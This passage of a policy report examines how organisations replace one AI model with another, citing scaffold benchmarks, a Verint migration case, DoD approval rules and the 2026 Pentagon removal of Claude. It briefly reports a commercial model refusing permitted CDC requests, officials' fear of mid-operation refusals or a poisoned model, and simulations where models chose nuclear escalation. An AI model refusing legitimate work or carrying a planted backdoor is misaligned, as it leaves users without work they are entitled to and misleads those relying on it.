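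Nebius's model solves 49.7% of the problems when run in OpenHands, where its training records came from, and 20.4% when run in mini-swe-agent. The test conditions may not match exactly, because the 49.7% is a previously published score and the researchers measured the 20.4% themselves, but the 29-point gap is too big for that to explain.

Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that the extra training causes the sensitivity, because the base versions vary much less between scaffolds. The base models' scores span 21.0 and 13.6 points, while the trained models' span 27.8 to 44.2. But the base models start much lower, so the same drop in points is a larger share of their score. Qwen3-32B falls by 72%, from 29.0 to 8.0, which is a larger percentage than for three of the four trained models. SWE-Lego falls the most, because OpenCode could not parse its tool-call format. Without its OpenCode score,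 SWE-Lego falls by only 29%.

The table is therefore weaker evidence about the cause of the problem than about its size. In 15 of 16 comparisons, the trained model scores higher than its own base version in the same scaffold, and the exception is again the parsing failure. The extra training seems to raise scores across scaffolds, including unfamiliar ones, but it raises them most in scaffolds like the one that produced the records.

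Published scores are therefore a poor guide to choosing a replacement. SERA-32B has the highest score of the six in OpenHands, but in Claude Code it gets 33.4%, the worst result of the four trained models.

Closed models can also perform better in one scaffold than in others. *AGENCYBENCH* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared the researchers' own scaffold with development kits from OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks such as building a small game or researching a company. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 50.8 in the researchers' scaffold, 47.1 in OpenAI's kit and 71.3 in Anthropic's. GPT-5.2 scored 57.4, 58.7 and 53.5, in the same order.

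Switching from Opus 4.5 to GPT-5.2 within Anthropic's kit would lower a customer's score by 17.8 points. Moving to OpenAI's kit as well would reduce the loss to 12.6 points. In the researchers' neutral scaffold, the same switch would raise the score by 6.6 points. Li and colleagues call this a home-field advantage, but it is uneven. OpenAI's kit gives GPT-5.2 only 1.3 points more than the neutral scaffold does, and the open-weight GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2 also do best in Anthropic's kit. The researchers suspect that developers trained those two models to work with it. The comparison used only 10 scenarios, so the direction of the Opus result is more reliable than its size.

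Public leaderboards show similar jumps. Zhang and colleagues cite one on which Opus 4.5's score rose from 45.9% to 55.4% when it moved from a standard scaffold to Claude Code. The six leading models in the standard scaffold scored within 4.9 points of each other. Different teams with different budgets built these scaffolds, so it is hard to say what caused the change.

Maven's users reached Claude through Palantir's model-agnostic platform. Claude may therefore have benefited less from the surrounding software than it does in Anthropic's own Claude Code, and performance may have dropped less when another model replaced it. This inference rests on evidence from general-purpose tools, because Palantir has published no scores for Maven.

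### Signs that much carries over

Some tests keep the same model and change only the scaffold. They cannot measure substitution loss directly, but they can show whether a candidate replacement depends on one kind of scaffold. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports results for that open-weight model in eight configurations of six scaffold families, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. Depending on the configuration, the model solved 65.5% to 74.2% of the tasks on DeepSWE, a test of software repair, and 84.1% to 90.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks.

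These drops of 12% and 7% from best to worst score are far smaller than those of the older models in Thangarajah and colleagues' table. DeepSeek, which ran the tests itself, credits the result to training the model on many tool formats and styles of interaction. The 8.7-point drop on DeepSWE is still enough to change how the model ranks against its competitors. Its best score is level with the 74.0% of Anthropic's Opus 5, and its worst is below the 67.5% of the open-weight Kimi K3.

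*HarnessNet* (Qiu, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2026) tested substitution directly by holding the scaffold fixed and changing the model, in a simulation where an agent does household tasks by reading and writing text. The study began with four linked agents, all running the small model Qwen3.5-9B. A stronger model then repeatedly rewrote the agents' prompts and code, using the record of failed tasks, and the share of tasks completed rose from about 17% to about 70%.

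The researchers then put two other small models into the finished scaffold without adapting it. Google's Gemma 4 completed 68.8% of the 109 test tasks, one task fewer than Qwen3.5-9B. Ornith 1.5 completed 49.5%, about 20 points below Qwen. All three models had failed most of the tasks without the scaffold, so much of what the scaffold had gained from Qwen's failures also helped the other two.

Ornith did worse than Gemma, even though Ornith is a further-trained version of Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma comes from a different company. An integrator who reasonably expected a model from the same family to be the safer choice would have been wrong here. One simulation with three small models can't establish a rule, but it is a good reason to test candidates instead of guessing from their ancestry.

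Prompts are the part of a scaffold that engineers are most likely to have tuned for one model. Qiu and colleagues moved the rewritten prompts to the new models together with the rewritten code, so their result doesn't show how the prompts alone would have performed. Zhang and colleagues mention a less successful transfer on Terminal-Bench, where a scaffold tuned for one model scored lower with another.

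Office work gives the clearest example of a scaffold making almost no difference. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built with investment bankers, such as valuing a company in a spreadsheet and preparing slides for a client. The tasks took human bankers five hours on average, and a typical one has about 150 grading criteria. Across three open-source scaffolds, Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 52.9 and 53.2, and GPT-5.2 between 54.5 and 56.7.

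Replacing Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.2 would therefore have raised scores slightly in every scaffold, by 1.5 to 3.8 points. None of the three scaffolds comes from Anthropic or OpenAI, so neither model was running in its developer's own scaffold, which probably explains much of the contrast with AgencyBench. But GPT-5.2 took longer per task, averaging 1,771 seconds in OpenHands compared with 704 for Opus 4.6, and 977 compared with 702 in OpenCode. Someone waiting for an answer during an operation would notice this delay sooner than a two-point change in quality.

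Lau and colleagues also added two kinds of text to the prompts, one explaining banking conventions and the other describing the expected layout. Both raised the scores of several models. Such text is written for the task rather than for a particular model, so an organisation that keeps it in its integration layer can give it to any replacement. In Thangarajah and colleagues' experiments, asking two of the trained models to write a plan before starting also raised scores, by about 2 points in both Claude Code and OpenCode. This step is easy to add, but it would recover only a fraction of the largest losses in their table.

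The studies suggest that an integrator with a competent, neutral scaffold can usually switch between models of similar strength and lose at most a few points. Losses of 10 points or more are more likely when the old model ran in its maker's own scaffold, or when the new model was narrowly trained or is weaker than the old one. These results come mostly from coding and office tasks that can be graded with a script or a list of criteria, and none come from intelligence analysis or military planning.

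### Same score, different behaviour

Two models can have the same average score and still fail on different tasks. In BankerToolBench, Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were the most evenly matched pair. Opus did better on 54% of the tasks, and each model was strong on a different, varied set. Replacing one with the other would barely change the overall score, but some tasks that used to succeed would fail, and users would have to learn which ones.

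The kinds of mistake change too. Lau and colleagues ran nine models in the same scaffold and found that GPT-5.4 led on technical correctness and consistency between files, while Opus 4.6 led on presentation and disclosing risks. Opus 4.6 produced spreadsheets that looked finished but often contained typed-in numbers instead of formulas. Bankers consider this unacceptable because nobody can trace where such numbers came from or update them. Reviewers who have learned to look for one model's typical errors may miss those of its replacement.

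Models differ in which tools they use, and this affects the rest of the system. AgencyBench counted the tool calls each model made in one shared scaffold. Opus 4.5 used 45.5% of its calls to run commands directly on the computer, while Qwen-3-235B used 77.6% of its calls for file operations. Grok 4.1 Fast searched the web more than most. Blocking direct commands at the depot would have hampered Opus 4.5 much more than Qwen. A monitor that flags unusual tool use would also need a new baseline after a change of model.

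The models also responded differently to correction. In the same study, a simulated user told each model which requirements its work had failed to meet. After one round, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had each passed 28.1% of the tasks. After a second, GPT-5.2 reached 53.1% and Gemini 37.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed at 9.4% and kept to its mistaken approach despite the criticism. The depot's supervisor corrects drafts every morning, so a model that responds poorly to correction could slow the work even if its first drafts were just as good.

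A model's instruction-following can change even when its name stays the same. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. When the prompt asked for code and nothing else, the share of answers that would run directly fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code. A person would have ignored the marks, but software that ran the answer unedited would have failed. Those models are long out of date, but the same failure is plausible in any scaffold that depends on a reply having an exact form.

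For a weapons-adjacent system, the most important part of conduct is what the model recommends. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios about military escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did. All seven models' recommendations also varied by country, and were often milder for China and Russia than for the United States and the United Kingdom.

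By this measure, switching from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o would have changed the advice less than switching to Qwen2 72B. A user could not have predicted this from the models' coding scores. The scenarios were short written questions, though, so the results may not apply to a staff officer who uses a model with real data and can ask it to reconsider.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used a longer simulation in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. All three were willing to use nuclear weapons, and none ever chose to give in or withdraw. Their patterns of escalation differed. GPT-5.2, for example, was restrained in games with no deadline but escalated sharply when there was one.

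These were games in which the models played national leaders, a role no one has given them in Maven. The result still matters for testing a replacement, because an integrator that tried GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have judged it cautious. Military planning involves many deadlines, so tests of a new model need to include them, and the integrator needs to run the same scenarios on the old model for comparison.

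## What determines how long a replacement takes

In March 2026, as the Pentagon prepared to remove Claude from its classified networks, a source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping models was simple. The magazine estimated that the swap itself would take minutes, but the Pentagon allowed six months. Most of that time goes to the steps before and after the swap.

### Six stages, some of which overlap

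Replacing a model involves obtaining the new one, connecting it to the scaffold, adapting the prompts and tools, testing the result, getting it approved and retraining the users. Final tests have to wait for the adapted prompts, but the approval process can start earlier, because reviewers can look into the model's origins while engineers are still working on the prompts. Users can practise on a test version if the organisation lets them.

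Suppose the depot loses its model. The table gives invented durations, in working days, for three situations. In the first column, the depot is on an ordinary commercial network. In the other two, it belongs to a military base and runs on a classified network, and the columns differ in whether another team on that network already uses the replacement model.

| Stage | Commercial network | Classified, model already there | Classified, model new |
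|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain | 1 | 2 | 30 |
| Connect | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Adapt | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Test | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Approve | 5 | 10 | 60 |
| Retrain users | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Sum of the stages | 20 | 34 | 112 |
| Time until the system is back | 10 | 29 | 95 |

On the commercial network, the company reviews the new provider's terms while the engineers work, and users practise during the tests. The depot is running again after 1 + 1 + 3 + 5 = 10 days.

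The classified network allows less overlap. Assume that the security review starts when the model arrives, that reviewers need five more days after the tests to read the results, and that users can't touch the system until it has approval. Then

time = obtain + max(approve, connect + adapt + test + 5) + retrain

If the model is already on the network, the replacement takes 2 + max(10, 22) + 5 = 29 working days. If the model is new to the network, it takes 30 + max(60, 22) + 5 = 95 working days, or 19 weeks.

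If better software cut the 17 days of connecting, adapting and testing to 7, the 29-day replacement would take 19 days. The 95-day replacement would take just as long as before, because the engineers were already finishing long before the reviewers. On a slow network, an organisation gains far more by getting a second model approved in advance than by writing better adapters.

Approval may take longer than the 60 days. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that software changes there can be "excruciating" and that even installing Microsoft Office takes months.

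### How one company replaces a retired model

Businesses replace models regularly because the companies that host them keep retiring old ones. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe how their employer, the customer-service software company Verint, handles these migrations. Verint has over a dozen products that use language models and has had to migrate about once a year. Each retirement affects every product built on the model, and the company has to finish migrating them before the host removes the model. Companies also migrate to cut costs, get faster replies or enter a region where the old model isn't available.

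The case study is a system that answers questions from call-centre staff using documents supplied to it. It handles 5.3 million chats a month in six regions, and its model, Claude 3 Haiku, was nearing retirement. Comparing replacements was hard because engineers had developed the prompt with the old model, so a good candidate might do badly only because the prompt didn't suit it. Writing the best possible prompt for every candidate would have taken too long. Verint therefore tried all the candidates with nearly the same prompt and left most of the prompt work for those that survived. The framework has six steps:

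1. Choose candidates that have passed the company's checks on bias, privacy, licensing and cost. Eleven models did.
2. Drop models that can't keep to the required output format. Both of OpenAI's gpt-oss models failed here. Qwen3-32B had similar trouble until engineers added examples to its prompt.
3. Count how often each model answers "I don't know", and compare its correctness with the old model's.
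4. Drop models that decline to answer much more often, reply more slowly or get more answers wrong. This removed four, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was too slow.
5. Check the style of the answers, and if necessary improve the prompt and test again. Verint dropped Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode at this point because it raised the share of badly styled answers from 2.1% to 7.5% on the company's own questions.
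6. Choose the models that together cover every region and function at the best price and quality.

Verint picked the open-weight Qwen3-32B as its main model and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for work with uploaded files.

For step 3, Verint had Claude 4 Sonnet grade the answers, then measured how far it could trust the grades. Three people judged 146 answers by hand. On the company's own questions, the best version of the automatic grader accepted about 91% of the correct answers but also 38% of the wrong ones. If *t* is the share of correct answers it accepts and *f* the share of wrong ones, the chance that an accepted answer is really correct is

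P(correct | accepted) = t / (t + f)

which is 0.905 / (0.905 + 0.375), or about 71%. By the same reasoning, an answer the grader rejects still has a 13% chance of being correct. Casey and colleagues repeated the calculation many times with slightly different values of *t* and *f*, since 146 hand-judged answers can't pin these down exactly. This gave them a range for the difference between two models instead of a single figure.

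Qwen3-32B beat the old model by 9.8 percentage points on the company's questions by this method, with a 90% interval of 4.2 to 16.2. It also replied in a little over half the time. The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. The formula treats every answer as equally likely to be right or wrong before grading, which pulls all scores toward 50% and probably makes the gaps between models look too small.

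Verint was also stricter in practice than its written rule requires. Step 4 removes models that are measurably worse than the old one, but the company dropped Nova Lite and Gemma 3 27B because it couldn't show that they were better. Casey and colleagues concede that their small test sets may have led them to reject some usable models. A company with a deadline and few candidates might prefer to keep such models.

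The hand-judged answers take the longest to produce, but Verint can reuse them at the next migration. An organisation that builds such a set before it loses a model can start testing as soon as the replacement is connected. A planned retirement also gives customers a period when they can compare the new model with the old one while both are running. Customers had no such period in June 2026, when Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone after a US export-control order (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). An organisation in that position can compare a new model only with the answers it saved from the old one.

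### Rewriting prompts without losing instructions

Verint also tested whether a prompt written for Nova 2 Lite would beat the old one. Its engineers wrote one by hand following Amazon's advice, and generated others with Amazon's automatic prompt optimiser and a research tool called MIPROv2. None of the new prompts was clearly better on both test sets. The prompt from Amazon's optimiser scored about 3 points lower on public questions, and MIPROv2 improved results on the company's questions partly by making the model decline to answer more often.

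Davari, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation*, offer an explanation for why rewriting can backfire. They treat prompt migration as an optimisation problem:

minimise R_T(p), with p in N(p_S)

Here p is a prompt, R_T(p) is the new model's expected error with that prompt, p_S is the prompt that engineers tuned for the old model, and N(p_S) is the set of prompts that keep its useful parts. Ordinary optimisers do not apply the constraint. They rewrite the prompt to fix the cases the model got wrong, and may delete an instruction that was working. Davari and colleagues call this "instruction loss".

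The depot's prompt might include a rule never to list a part as available if it is reserved for another vehicle. If the new model formats its first summaries badly, an optimiser could drop that rule in the same edit that fixes the formatting, and nobody would notice until two vehicles were waiting for one part.

The TRAS method also learns from successes. After each batch of test cases, a language model comments on the failures and separately lists the instructions that seem to have produced the correct answers. It then uses both to rewrite the prompt.

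The researchers moved prompts tuned for GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o on five reasoning tasks. Without any changes, the old prompts beat generic ones by 1.0 to 3.4 points. On questions about a table of penguins, 15 rounds of ordinary optimisation lowered accuracy from 95.8% to 92.3%, while TRAS raised it to 98.0%. On a task about geometric shapes, the unchanged prompt scored 58.2%, ordinary optimisation reached 75.1% and TRAS reached 84.5%. Keeping the old prompt would therefore have done little harm on the penguin task, but on the shapes task it would have left accuracy 26 points below what TRAS achieved.

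This fits Verint's experience. Its prompt already worked well on the new model, so there was little to gain by changing it. Engineers can save time by testing the old prompt first and rewriting it only where the new model fails. TRAS needed about 2,800 to 9,000 calls to GPT-4o per task. That is a modest load for a commercial service but could be a burden on a classified network with little spare computing power. An agent also has more to adapt than these systems did, because its tool descriptions and stopping rules may need changes too.

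### What a model change triggers on a military network

US federal agencies call accreditation an authorization to operate, or ATO. A senior official, called the authorizing official, grants it after accepting the security risks of a particular system. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) says that the infrastructure hosting a model needs an ATO but the model itself does not. It says that adding a model to an approved system will "typically not require a new system authorization".

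The model still needs a security assessment. The team scans it for vulnerabilities and records its supplier, training and test results in the whole system's approval file. If a scan of the supporting software finds a serious flaw, administrators must fix it and the team must retest the model. If they can't fix it before deployment, the authorizing official can refuse approval or accept the risk in writing. The official also decides whether the new model changes the system's risk enough to require a new authorization.

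On paper, a model swap is a fairly minor change, but *Outpaced* (Carroll 2026), a Georgetown University policy brief, gives reasons to expect more delay in practice. Program managers have to report "significant" changes, but the rules do not define the word precisely. An authorizing official may be responsible for hundreds of systems with only a few staff. Officials are held responsible for security breaches but not for late software, so asking for more paperwork is the safe choice for them. A program manager who isn't sure whether a change is significant can either install it and risk a reprimand or wait months for an answer.

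Carroll looked for official figures on how long approvals take and found none. She cites a cybersecurity firm's survey of its own 20 projects, in which approval took up to 36 months. More than half of those projects lost time waiting for login credentials or access to a portal.

These long waits mostly affect systems seeking approval for the first time. By Carroll's account, applicants spend much of the time finding an official with the right authority and learning what that person requires. For a system that already has an ATO, this work is done. The system may also run on a platform that the government has already approved, which can meet over 80% of the security requirements for the software on it. Carroll names Palantir's Foundry as one of these platforms. A new model inside an established Palantir system should therefore be approved much faster than a new company's product containing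 the same model.

A system that handles the most restricted intelligence needs an ATO from the intelligence agencies as well as the military one, and the two can require different documents and tests. The second approval probably matters much more for targeting software, which depends on intelligence feeds, than for software used at a depot.

An ATO is mainly a judgement about security. Under the department's guide, authorizing officials should consider a model's performance but are not responsible for it. A model could pass every security scan and still give worse advice than the one it replaced, so the organisation needs separate tests of quality. The Department of Defense's *TE of AIES Guidebook* (2025), its guide to testing AI-enabled systems, calls for continued evaluation as developers refine a model, to check that the deployed system still fits its purpose.

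Weapons face stricter rules. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09) covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. According to the department, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before its development and deployment unless it qualifies for an exemption. Scharre (2023), commenting on the directive, quotes a further requirement that trained operators can readily understand the controls. A language model that only advises planners doesn't clearly fall under the directive. Two systems could use the same new model and face very different checks, depending on whether the model is part of a weapon or part of the software that informs the weapon's user.

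### Faster approval and the 30-day target

Officials and Congress created several faster routes to approval in 2025 and 2026. In April 2025, the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, Katie Arrington, announced a fast-track process that would use AI tools to shorten approvals that took months or years (Waterman, 2025). That September, the Defense Department, now also called the Department of War (2025), introduced a new approach to security risk based on continuous monitoring. The defense policy law for fiscal year 2026 then required deadlines for authorization to operate (ATO) decisions, a way to appeal stalled decisions, and written reasons for delays.

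Carroll thinks the law could change officials' behaviour, because it is the only one of these reforms that holds them accountable for being slow. But it does not bind the intelligence agencies. It is too early to judge how well the September 2025 approach works. An older reform, the continuous ATO, lets a team release updates without a new authorization for each one if it constantly monitors its security. This would suit frequent model changes, but in July 2025 the department was still working out how AI systems could qualify.

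In an AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the department's chief digital and AI office to arrange with providers for the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of their public release (Department of War, 2026). The department must treat this as a "primary procurement criterion" when it buys models. Hegseth also set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law. He told program managers to buy systems with replaceable parts that other companies can connect to without the main contractor's help.

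The target of 30 calendar days allows about 21 working days. In the depot example, getting a new model onto a classified network takes 30 working days before the review begins. To meet the target, the provider would have to deliver the model around the day of its public release, and officials would have to accept most of the evidence in advance. The Department of War prepared for part of this in May 2026, when it named eight companies that would help put their technology on its classified networks.

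The target could also lead programs to shorten the wrong stages, testing and user training. An official can reject a model in a security review, but nobody in the ATO process has to refuse one because users had too little practice or engineers tested too few scenarios. Hegseth argues in his memorandum that the dangers of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". A program manager who is running late might well read this as permission to cut testing short.

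### What users have to relearn

People who work with a model for months learn which requests it handles badly and which answers to double-check. Much of this knowledge stops being useful when the model changes. Kahn, who studies automation bias (the tendency to leave too much to a machine), told Scientific American she worried that the risk of it would be slightly higher early in the transition. People would check for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones.

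Suppose the depot's old model made an error in 10 summaries out of 100, usually by leaving out a part on back order. The supervisor knew to look for this and caught 8 of the 10. The new model also makes 10 errors, but it tends to confuse parts with similar numbers, and the supervisor catches only 4. The number of errors that reach the workshop has tripled from 2 to 6, but a benchmark that scores only the model would show no loss because the two models are equally accurate.

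The danger is greatest while the supervisor still feels experienced. A new employee would check everything, but someone who has used the page for a year sees the same screen and may not realise how much has changed behind it.

According to Scientific American, the heaviest users are the most exposed to disruption from a replacement because they have the most customised workflows and know the old model's weaknesses best. They could also be the most useful testers. If the depot ran both models on the same reports for two weeks, the supervisor could compare the drafts and list the new model's typical errors for everyone else. An immediate ban would prevent this comparison because the old model has to be still running.

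### Civilian agencies that dropped Claude

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Most had to stop at once, while the Pentagon had six months, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. The agencies' replacements therefore all began on the same day. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* collected many of the agencies' responses in the following week.

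| Agency | Use of Claude | Replacement | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Department | StateChat, an internal chatbot | OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | Days; one week for custom versions |
| Treasury | Coding by about 100 engineers | OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, with Grok on trial | About a week |
| Health and Human Services | General use by staff | ChatGPT and Gemini | Days |
| Office of Personnel Management | Trial of summarising and drafting | None named | Use stopped within days |
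| NASA | Two chatbots, one still planned | None named | Up to six months allowed |

StateChat is the closest match to a military system because it also uses Palantir's software. The Star's *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report from 3 March, described a memo announcing the change four days after the order. Staff who had built their own assistants on Claude had until 6 March to move them. A person familiar with the system told FedScoop that the ban proved the department was right to build StateChat on several models.

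The department switched quickly, but to an older model. Defense One's *StateChat users move to older AI model as State dumps Anthropic* (2026) reported that GPT-4.1's training data ended in May 2024, 13 months before that of the Claude version it replaced. A diplomat asking about recent events would have had to supply more of the background. The quickest replacement is usually a model the organisation already has, which may not be the best one available.

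A Treasury spokesman said the engineers' move had "proceeded easily". Code is easy to check, and the engineers could use other approved tools.

An agency with no record of which products contain a model has to find them before it can replace the model, and some agencies had to do this with Claude. The security centre at the Department of Veterans Affairs used Claude through a product from another company, Andesite AI, which reached the model through Amazon's cloud. Health and Human Services switched off its staff's direct access at once, but for other systems it told its divisions only to map their dependencies and look for alternatives. FedScoop found Claude or Anthropic in about half of 20 agencies' published lists of AI uses, and considered this almost certainly an undercount.

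These cases show how fast an agency can move a general-purpose assistant when it has to. They are weaker evidence about quality, because the agencies published no before-and-after scores. A federal court paused the order on 26 March, and the General Services Administration, which buys technology for the government, restored Claude to its platforms, according to GSA (2026). An agency that took the full six months to plan might never have needed to switch.

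### How readily customers change models

We can't tell from forced moves how many customers would leave a provider by choice. People who use a model directly show some signs of loyalty to it. In May 2026, over two months after the order, Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reported that military users had been slow to give Claude up and that many people in government considered it better than its rivals. But the military also had a later deadline than everyone else and a harder approval process, so preference can't explain all of the delay.

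Lower prices may bring customers back to Claude. In October 2026 the General Services Administration announced a 40% discount on agencies' use of Claude, with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Without a minimum, an agency can return cheaply and leave again just as easily.

Verint's choice is the best evidence of a customer switching freely between providers. The retirement forced it to leave Claude 3 Haiku, but it could have stayed with Anthropic. Claude 4.5 Haiku was the most accurate of the final candidates, but it was in the highest price group and available in only one of the four regions that Verint listed outside its main US market. Qwen3-32B was in the lowest price group and available in all four, and Verint considered its accuracy good enough. The call-centre staff who read the answers had no say in the choice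 and may not have known which model they were using.

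## The Pentagon's replacement of Claude in 2026

Several civilian agencies replaced Claude within days of President Trump's order of 27 February 2026, but the Defense Department took about seven months. It was using Claude in the war with Iran, and no other language model was publicly known to be running on its classified networks. The department, its contractors and Palantir have given different accounts of when Maven Smart System stopped using Claude.

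### How the department came to depend on one model

The Department of War first used Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). From March 2025 it used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic offered to national security customers through its partners' platforms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret work. In June 2025 officials approved Claude for impact levels 4 and 5, and in July the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

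A company that began the same vetting in February 2026, at the same pace, would have received its clearance in August 2027, about a year after the Pentagon's deadline for removing Claude. The department therefore had to find replacements among companies that already had clearance or clear new ones much faster.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks with Anthropic, gave a commercial explanation for the Pentagon's dependence on the company. He told a podcast in March that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" in the department because its rivals had been less aggressive about winning large customers and sending engineers to work with them (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*). In September, he told Vincent and other reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its competitors.

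Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Claude was deeply integrated into Maven. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official, had described Claude as sitting "on top" of existing software. Both descriptions can be true, because a component on top of a system can still be hard to remove if many people have built their work around it.

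Anthropic had little control over Claude inside these networks. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores, and the monitoring software couldn't block a request or change a reply. Its usage policy was only a contract term. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic couldn't enforce the policy by technical means or directly see how the department used the model.

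### What the two sides disagreed about

The dispute grew out of talks in autumn 2025 about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction on use and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December until 4 March. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

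The Pentagon mainly objected to a supplier having the power to rule out military uses of its AI. Officials held that once the military buys a tool, it has its own standards and procedures for deciding how to use it, as Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) reported. In a statement carried by Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), the department objected to a vendor inserting itself "into the chain of command". It also said it did not intend to use AI for either of the purposes Anthropic wanted to exclude, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026).

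In January, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Anthropic afterwards asked Palantir whether the operation had used its model. Anthropic has called the question routine, but the Pentagon and Palantir saw it as a possible threat to their access. By Ma's account, Michael worried that a guardrail or refusal could disable the software during the next such raid. When he explained this to Hegseth, it was a "whoa moment" for the department's leaders. Michael also raised the possibility that a rogue developer could "poison the model" so that it failed or misled its military users.

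Anthropic's reasons for the two limits were partly technical. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. The company also argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic also described both limits as essential to its founding purpose. A more reliable model could resolve the concern about autonomous warfare, but it would not remove the conflict with that purpose.

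Amodei answered the chain-of-command argument by saying that the limits covered broad areas of use, not operational decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

The fear that Claude would refuse a request in mid-operation had some basis. In 2025 a commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. But Claude Gov was a different version, and Anthropic had no backdoor into it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government had conceded by August that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. A replacement from another company could also refuse a request. The government's remaining argument was that it could no longer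 trust Anthropic.

### The designation and the six-month deadline

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but that the department had many other vendors. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Korean War-era Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in California, later counted it against the government that these threats treated Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

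Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to do so. Hegseth then announced the designation on X and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, "effective immediately" (Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026).

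According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a supply-chain-risk designation lets the government exclude companies whose products could expose it to threats such as spying or sabotage. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and the department notified Anthropic the next day. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed "as soon as practical" and within 180 days. The deadline was therefore 2 September.

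The department required Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months, but it also told contractors to stop dealing with the company. Palantir had to keep Maven working until it had a replacement for Claude. Its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, later said that Palantir had been "stuck in the middle" and still worked with Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic*). By then Lin had ruled that the ban on all commercial activity was illegal.

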